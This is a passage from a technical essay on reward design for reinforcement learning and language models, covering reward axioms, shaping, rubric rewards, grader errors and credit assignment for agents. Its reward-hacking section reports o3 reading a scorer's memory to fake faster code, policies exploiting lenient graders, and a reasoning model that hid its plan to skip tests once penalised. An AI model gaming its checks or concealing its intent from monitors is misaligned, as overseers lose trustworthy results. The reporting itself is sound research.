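Let B be the empty history, and let the reward r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the usual rule for a discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

The two-room task breaks this rule. The better choice in the second room is always the colour that was not pressed in the first, so one of the two first presses would have to reverse the gap between the futures. A factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that. Alice can solve the problem by recording the first button in the state and giving a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour in the second room.

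Ordinary tasks can easily break the fifth axiom, but a designer can often repair the failure by adding to the state. So completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt as a claim about goals in general. Most people have no settled view on most pairs of outcomes, and having no view differs from finding two outcomes equally good. A reward can often match every comparison a person does make, but it also ranks the pairs the person left open, and those rankings affect what the agent learns.

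### Limits on average risk

Independence fails for some practical goals. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 but has a 2% crash risk, or a slow route, which earns 4 with no risk. It can also stay parked, which earns nothing with no risk. Its owner wants the highest average earnings with an average crash risk of at most 1%.

The fast route exceeds the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin and stays parked if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the robot takes its planned route. Over both outcomes, the fast plan earns an average of 5 with a 1% risk, while the slow plan earns an average of 2 with no risk. The fast plan is now better, although the owner made the same change to both.

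The best plan is to take each route half the time, for average earnings of 7 at a risk of 1%. No single reward ranks this plan above all others. The robot does best by always taking the fast route if the penalty for a crash is low, and by always taking the slow route if the penalty is high. At the penalty where the two routes score the same, every mixture of them also gets that score, so the reward doesn't favor an even split.

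Bowling and colleagues defend the axiom by pointing to what such goals imply. Whether the robot should take the fast route today can depend on how likely it was to stay parked, even after the coin has landed tails. That is strange for a single decision but less strange for a safety rule covering a whole fleet, where the owner often cares about an average.

Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) found that most multi-objective, risk-sensitive and "modal" tasks cannot be expressed with a single Markov reward. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Using several rewards helps. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards. In the two-room task, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and Alice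 could require at least one of each.

### Scoring a finished response

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom becomes unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history. Any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms can therefore be written as a reward. But computing this reward may require a complete memory of the past, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

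Language models largely avoid the Markov problem because their state contains the prompt and every token so far. A reward given with the end token can depend on the whole response and still be Markov. If the task is to name two different colours, a checker can give 1 to "red blue" and "blue red" and 0 to "red red". The two-room counterexample therefore matters little for training on single responses. The problem can return when a model works with files or databases, which may change in ways that its text does not record.

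The first four axioms still matter, because under them a reward can score each response but not how often the model gives it. Suppose a developer wants a model to choose heads and tails equally often. A fixed reward can score the two answers equally, but then a model that always says "heads" does just as well. The KL-penalised objective used in RLHF can give an even split the highest score, because its penalty depends on the probability the model gives to each response. To that extent, preference training already uses an objective that goes beyond the reward hypothesis.

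These theorems show when a suitable reward exists, but not how to find it. Developers who estimate it with a Bradley–Terry model also have to assume that all raters share one scale.

### "Three Dogmas" and the pragmatist reply

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on this work to argue that the field should treat the reward hypothesis with more care, though not abandon it. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. The paper counts the hypothesis as the third dogma and argues for dropping the other two, which are concentrating on environments at the expense of agents and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution.

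They question completeness by comparing walking on the beach with eating breakfast, two experiences that may have no common measure. They question independence with a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both decisions are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The outcome in the remaining 89% differs between the two decisions but is the same for both options within each, so no utility function can produce this pair of choices.

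Such choices may not count against the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from how the person behaves in pursuing them. Someone who changes one of the choices after seeing the arithmetic probably made a mistake, but if they understand the arithmetic and still keep both choices, no single reward can represent their goal.

Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026. Hadi reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* that Michael DeWeese defended reward on pragmatist grounds during the discussion. DeWeese argued that brains already have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for experiences as different as walking on a beach and eating an apple. He added that apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts that limited brains use. Abel agreed that it was worth understanding what a reward commits people to, whether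 or not they accept it in the end.

DeWeese's reply is a good reason to expect a single reward to be useful in many cases. But someone can choose between any two things and still violate the axioms, as many people do with Allais's gambles. The biology is also disputed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features instead of carrying one uniform signal.

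Hamidi and Deacon base their own case against a single reward partly on survival. An animal has to keep its temperature and other conditions within lethal limits, so its drives act more like the robot's risk limit than like quantities to maximise. They also argue that completeness fails because nobody can rank species that live in different niches. That argument is weaker, because an animal could have complete preferences about its own life even if there is no evolutionary ranking of species.

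### Does reward belong to the agent?

In 2026 Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, argued that reward belongs to the agent. This reverses Sutton and Barto's convention, which puts the calculation of reward in the environment.

There is a good case for separating reward from the world in which an agent acts. Two robots could work in the same kitchen, one rewarded for cleanliness and the other for speed. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. The kitchen has no preferences, so they must come from outside it.

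For language models, they usually come from the developer. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that the reward in RL research is most often a function that a person has explicitly programmed. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) provides an example in which a language model searches for documents and then answers a question. Its reward is

answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress.

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always earns more than a completely wrong one. However, an answer that scores 0.6 after a fully successful search earns 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress. The developers chose the figure of 0.25, which the documents and search engine do not determine, after trying several values on saved attempts.

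Goldberg is therefore right that this reward is not a fact about the world the model searches. But it doesn't belong to the model either. The training code calculates it, and people can use the finished model without that calculation. Bowling and colleagues cover this arrangement under "objective goals", where a designer has the preferences and sends rewards to a separate learner. Goldberg's description fits only if "agent" means the whole training system, including the developer's code. Even when a language model judges its own responses, the developer normally chooses that method and writes the criteria.

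Even when a designer chooses the reward, the right choice still depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A developer who moves a model to a new environment may therefore have to change the reward even if the goal stays the same.

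## How far does reward design work as a general tool?

For decades, most RL research used tasks that came with a reward, such as the score in an Atari game. Many developers now start from a behavior they want, such as careful medical advice or sportsmanlike driving, and design a reward to produce it.

### Rewards written by hand

Designing rewards can take work even in games. Mathewson says OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a team video game, learned from a weighted sum of many signals that Dota experts had chosen. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's GT Sophy, which outraced champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo, received a reward for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow opponents that were fast enough rather than risk a collision, so the developers added a reward for passing.

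Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal by rewarding it for moving closer. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward on each lap.

The same thing can happen in the three-cell corridor. Suppose the developer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step right. Walking straight out now has a return of 2.17, but stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever has a return of 2.63.

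Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel, and the extra rewards always add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

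With potentials of 1, 2 and 3 for the three cells and 0 outside, a step right from cell 1 adds 0.8 to the reward and the step back subtracts 1.1. Walking out now has a return of −0.19 and going back and forth has a return of −1. The difference is 0.81, the same as without shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most of RL's successes with robots used simpler shaping that lacks this guarantee.

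### An audit of driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on RL for self-driving cars. At least 13 included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually go with good driving, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

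The team then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards that could be checked this way, seven scored the crash higher.

A second test measured how much risk each reward allows. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores −200 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked have the same average score if two trips in three succeed, which is one crash every 25 kilometres. A car that crashes slightly less often would score better by driving.

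None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, driving would score better than not driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for such a teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A larger crash penalty also has a drawback, because a car that drives badly at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves.

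### Trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed also used trial and error, and then tested how well it works.

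In one study, 30 people with RL experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

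For 16 of the 30, the best policy under the submitted reward did not achieve the goal in every layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 at every step, so the agent never eats even though the ranking looks sensible. Most participants (83%) similarly judged how good each state was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

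Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, their rankings at discount rates of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated. The experiments used a single toy task, so the figures may not carry over to other work. However, the experiments show that experienced people can get a reward wrong even when it consists of only four numbers.

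### A written reward as evidence

Designers make these mistakes partly because they write rewards with particular situations in mind. In Booth and colleagues' study, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it meets it.

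Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment. The probability that a designer whose true reward is w would write the reward w̃ is proportional to

e^(β × U),

where U is the average true reward, under w, of the behavior that w̃ produces in training. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probable true ones. Since Alice's training ground had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The agent should therefore remain as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

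Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot safe. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the average is 0 and a short cut through lava still looks attractive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a planner that avoids risk. In small grid worlds, their agent avoided the lava even when the designer had not built a lava detector. The inference takes a lot of computation, because in principle it requires working out the behavior that each reward the designer might have written would produce. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate reward for each training environment and inferring one true reward from them.

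### Rubric rewards

For language models, developers can now write much of the reward in ordinary language. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models on questions in medicine and science whose answers have no simple check.

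For each question, a language model first reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then generates 16 responses. A second language model, the grader, decides whether each response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if response y to prompt x meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then updates the policy as usual. With a single criterion that compares the final answer with a stored one, this is the same as RLVR.

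One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but it is safer to start with about 150. The table applies the shortened criteria, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights, to two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq and answer B recommends 150.

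| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No |
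| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3, so answer A scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, even though it is dangerous, and answer B scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. That partial reward does no harm when the group contains safer answers, because GRPO compares responses with one another. But if all 16 responses recommend the full dose, training will reinforce whichever presents it best.

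Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on another 1,000.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, grader gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
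| RL, grader compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubrics with reference answers | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up rubric items with fixed weights. A reference answer alone gave most of the gain over a plain mark out of ten, and the rubric added about 4 points.

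HealthBench also scores responses by rubric, so it favours models trained on rubrics. The best rubric method beat the plain mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a grader.

Researchers have since extended rubrics to other kinds of work. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train agents with guidance from subject experts, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies them to other tasks that can't be checked automatically.

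### Graders and their errors

A grader can write an explanation before it gives its verdict, so that the verdict can depend on the reasoning. Some developers also train the grader with RL. J1, a 2025 method, gives the grader two responses, one of which is already known to be better, and rewards it for reasoning its way to the correct choice.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked several graders to give an explanation and then decide whether each criterion was met. They compared the decisions with the majority vote of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The three models agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

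| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made many mistakes on this test, mostly by giving too much credit. Developers use such graders because they are cheap. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, against $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a training run that needs 300,000 gradings, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the cheaper grader would cost about $180 and the better one about $4,050.

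### Rewards from several sources

Developers often combine a rubric score with the result of an automatic check, a preference model's score or a penalty for length. As with the reward for document search, the weight given to each part determines what the model can sacrifice for a higher total. Rewarding good style only when the answer is correct prevents a stylish wrong answer from scoring higher than a plain correct one.

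A less obvious problem is that GRPO's scaling can hide how many checks a response passed. Suppose there are two responses and two checks, and the first response fails both. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the second response passes one check or both. A method called GDPO makes passing both count for more by scaling each reward separately before adding them. Before any further scaling, the advantages are then −1 and +1 if the second response passes one check, and −2 and +2 if it passes both.

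### Reward code written by language models

For robots and games, a language model can write the reward as a program. Eureka, a 2023 system, generates many candidate reward programs, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve the best one. In tests on 29 simulated tasks, mostly involving robots, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. However, someone has to give Eureka a separate measure of success for choosing between agents.

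In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced that measure with a model that watches the agents drive. GPT-4o takes a written goal and a list of the game's available variables and writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum of simpler parts. If a program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.

Training each agent takes a lot of compute, so the system first checks the programs against comparisons from earlier rounds. A program that agrees with P out of D comparisons scores (2P − D)/D. Agreeing with 8 out of 10 gives 0.6, and random guessing gives about 0. The system trains agents only on the highest-scoring programs. GPT-4.1 then compares videos and driving data from every pair of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the results. A person comments on the winner, and the next round begins.

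Ma and colleagues report that the system can produce agents competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward had been refined by experts over a long period. They used one car on one track, and one of the researchers gave all the human feedback. The method also automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues warned about. It selects rewards after 300 rounds of training with one algorithm and then trains the final agent for 1,500, so a reward that suits short training could be selected even if another would work better over the full 1,500 rounds.

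### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair because it blames an agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a substitute reward has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, and that even natural simplifications of the true reward can fail to meet them.

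A model can hack tests when it has access to the code that scores it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but its program searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that.

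The grader is often the weak point of a rubric. In the bicarbonate example, the fourth criterion requires both the calculation and a note about the lower dose. A careless grader could accept answer A's calculation alone, which would raise its score from 0.32 to 0.45.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that in a third of all wrongly credited criteria, the response met only one part of a compound requirement. In other cases, the grader credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a mention of the general topic. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two graders and checked its responses every 25 updates. The table gives the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three members of the panel rejected.

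| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A grader's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later, when the policy has learned which mistakes the grader makes.

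Yang and colleagues saw a similar split when training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent judge, on medical questions from outside the training data. Both scores rose at first. The independent score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then fell, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72%. A stricter judge would explain the lower independent scores, but not why they fell as the training grader's scores rose.

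### When the rubric is the problem

A better grader does not solve every problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare responses from the medical model trained with the stronger grader with those from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses became more complete by 1.07 points, but less concise by 2.91, less relevant by 1.10 and less accurate by 0.85. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things a response should contain and only 8.6% was for errors or faults it should avoid. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing the facts that belong in it. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

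The evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting, and the judges were language models that may share biases. Still, it gives reason to doubt that higher HealthBench scores show rubrics work. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric also preferred the original model to this one.

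Judges can also have biases unrelated to the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the known exploits. It provides a testbed that plants known biases in a judge, so researchers can study how a policy finds them.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Using a stronger grader has the best support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger grader instead of 2.26, and in their science runs it fell by 0.31 instead of 1.65.

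Stopping early also helps, if developers know when to stop. They can't tell from the training reward, which was still rising at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy generate responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each of the four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the point where the panel's score peaked.

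Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, so that no single trick always increases the reward. They score all responses to a prompt on the same reduced list, which keeps the comparison fair. The table shows the independent judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
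|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The ordinary run peaked above the late scores of both dropout runs, so a developer who could stop training at that peak would do better than by using dropout. But dropout costs almost nothing, and it is useful when the developer can't afford a good judge to find the peak.

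If three criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping each one half the time drops all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the independent score further.

There is only weak evidence that adding criteria to penalise known tricks helps. In "Rubrics as Rewards", removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes matter, so pitfall criteria written by experts might work better.

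Penalising a model for planning to cheat can backfire. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned to skip the tests of its code, and that a second model could catch this by reading the first model's reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that showed a plan to cheat, the model often still cheated but stopped writing down its intention.

### Two calls to take rewards seriously

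Mathewson's "The Reward Problem" separates how to maximise a given reward from where the reward comes from, two questions that RL researchers often treat as one. Mathewson thinks the field has neglected the second. Hand-written rewards suit programmed environments, but the real world isn't programmed, and writing a new reward function for every task would take too much work.

The essay argues that people should stop writing rewards by hand, based on Sutton's "bitter lesson" that building human ideas into AI systems does not help in the long run. People would still supply the judgements behind the rewards, and Mathewson wants better ways to ask for those judgements and large datasets from which to learn rewards. By 2024, RLHF was already learning rewards from human judgements, and over-optimisation had shown the limits of this approach.

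Mathewson answers several objections to asking where rewards come from. Some researchers say that a good algorithm should work with any reward, so the reward's origin doesn't matter. Mathewson replies that nobody can know this if researchers test only on simple rewards they wrote themselves. Others compare the question to asking where the labels in supervised learning come from. Mathewson replies that people do ask, and that supervised learning researchers have better habits of documenting their data. Others say that reward design is somebody else's job, and Mathewson asks them whose job it is.

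In December 2025 Steven Byrnes made a related appeal in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, but for a different reason. Byrnes thinks future AI systems may depend on RL much more than language models do, and that the wrong reward would make them indifferent to whether people live or die. A textbook may spend hundreds of pages on maximising the reward and only a few paragraphs on choosing it. Knox and colleagues had counted four such paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's book.

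Byrnes's main example is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to lies it detects. Rubric training has a milder version of this problem, because a criterion against false claims penalises only those the grader notices.

Byrnes proposes studying the human brain, whose innate drives sometimes produce compassion and respect for norms. If researchers understood how, they might be able to write a reward with similar effects, or find out that no such reward exists.

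Byrnes had contrasted a person who learns to drive in about a week with the years and billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars, and readers of the post questioned the comparison. One replied that a new driver has years of experience of the world and uses roads redesigned for human drivers over more than a century. Another agreed and added that rewards probably explain little of the gap. These objections weaken the example, but the case for studying rewards doesn't depend on people learning faster than machines.

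Byrnes conceded that it is controversial to say the brain uses RL, and that much depends on the definition. He said the brain does not run the algorithms in current machine learning papers, but does fit a broad definition based on Thorndike's Law of Effect.

Another reader thought the appeal also applied to language models. Their rewards often come from a written specification that another model interprets, yet most alignment research studies the results of a few existing training methods instead of trying different rewards. The rubric experiments of 2026 have begun to test different rewards, though mostly with small models and with other language models as judges.

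## Which parts of the classic problem does language model training still lack?

Most of the training described so far gives a model one prompt and scores one response. In the classic problem, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, and the agent may keep learning as long as it acts. Developers have also trained language models to use tools over many turns, so that each action affects what the model faces next. However, this training still relies on tasks that a computer can restart, and most models stop learning once training ends.

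### Tools and turns

A coding agent is a language model that works in turns. It writes a message containing a command, a computer runs the command, and the model reads the output before it writes again. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the token-level MDP to cover this. Transitions within a turn work as before, but when a token ends the turn, the next state also includes a reply from a tool or a user, which may be random.

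If yₖ is the model's message in turn k and oₖ is the reply, the probability of a whole episode is

P(τ | x) = π(y₁ | x) × P(o₁ | x, y₁) × π(y₂ | x, y₁, o₁) × P(o₂ | x, y₁, o₁, y₂) × …

The probabilities of the tools' replies don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient, as the environment's terms did in REINFORCE. GRPO therefore still works. The training code multiplies the gradient for the model's own tokens by the advantage and skips the tokens from tools.

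But the episode is no longer a bandit problem, because the model can't choose its whole response at the start. Suppose it has ten possible messages in each of two turns, and the reply to its first message can take two forms. There are 100 pairs of messages, but a complete plan must specify a second message for each possible reply, which makes 10 × 10² = 1,000 plans. A bandit could treat each plan as one action, but it would ignore what the agent learns between turns.

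Files can also change without the change appearing in the agent's text, so the full state includes the computer as well as the text, and the agent sees only part of that state.

### An early mistake in a coding task

Suppose an agent has to convert a program's data file to a new format and then rewrite the code that reads it. In turn 1 it chooses whether to back up the file. In turn 2 it runs the conversion, which corrupts the file one time in four. In turn 3 it restores the backup if it needs to and has one, then rewrites the code, which it gets right 80% of the time. The reward is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the tests can't pass with a corrupted file.

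With a backup, the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Without one, it succeeds 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the time. If it makes a backup in half its attempts, its chance of success, measured at the start of an attempt, is 70%. The table shows two attempts in which the agent takes the same actions.

| Event | Chance of success after it, attempt A | Chance of success after it, attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 |
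| The agent skips the backup | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The conversion runs | 0.8 (file intact) | 0 (file corrupted) |
| The agent writes correct code | 1 | 0 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each final reward. If that average is 0.7, every token in attempt A gets an advantage of +0.3 and every token in attempt B gets −0.7, before any scaling. Training on these attempts therefore makes the agent more likely to skip the backup and less likely to write correct code. These errors cancel out over enough attempts, because skipping the backup leads to success less often, but the agent may need many attempts to learn that.

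Credit for each turn would compare the chance of success before and after each action. Skipping the backup gets −0.1 in both attempts. Writing correct code gets +0.2 in attempt A and 0 in attempt B, where nothing could have helped. The conversion changed the chance of success by +0.2 in A and −0.6 in B, but those changes were luck, so they aren't credited to any action.

### Estimating credit for each turn

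Nobody gives the agent the numbers in the table. PPO's value network can estimate them, but it is another large model to train. A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describes several alternatives.

VinePPO restarts the model from a partial response, samples several continuations and counts how many succeed. For a mathematics problem, this takes only extra computation. For an agent, the system would also have to restore every file and account to its earlier state. Oh and colleagues point out that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

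GiGPO, a method for agents, compares whole attempts as GRPO does, but also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. In the coding task, attempts that reach turn 3 with a corrupted file and no backup would form their own group. Because they all fail, the second comparison gives correct code an advantage of 0 instead of a penalty. This comparison works only if different attempts reach the same state, which is common in a small game but less common in a large software project.

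Oh and colleagues use two models that developers often already have, the RL-trained model and the reference model it started from. They prove that, if the trained model is the best policy π* under the KL-penalised objective, then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = β ln(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)).

Here Q is the expected value after action a, and V is the value of the state, both under the penalised objective. The paper calls this quantity the progress advantage. It is the earlier formula for the best policy, applied to a single step with Q in place of the reward.

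If the reference model makes a backup half the time, β is 0.1, and the chances of success in the later turns stay fixed, the best policy makes a backup 88% of the time. Making a backup has an advantage of 0.1 × ln(0.88/0.5), or about +0.06, and skipping it has an advantage of 0.1 × ln(0.12/0.5), or about −0.14. These advantages differ by 0.2, which is also the difference between the two chances of success.

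The same formula shows what random replies change. Adding up the log-ratios over an episode gives

β Σ ln(π* / π_ref) = total reward − V(s₀) − Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − E V(sₜ₊₁)].

The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state was than expected. It is zero when there are no outside replies, as DPO requires. When a tool or a user can reply in several ways, the log-ratios no longer determine an episode's reward, although they still give each action's advantage.

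Oh and colleagues tested whether the progress advantage could pick the best of eight attempts at a task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed with each selection method.

| Way of choosing | Tool calls | Online shopping | General tasks | Airline service | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always using the likeliest token | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
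| Average of the eight attempts | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 54.7 |
| Best according to a trained reward model (ThinkPRM-14B) | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 | 54.9 |
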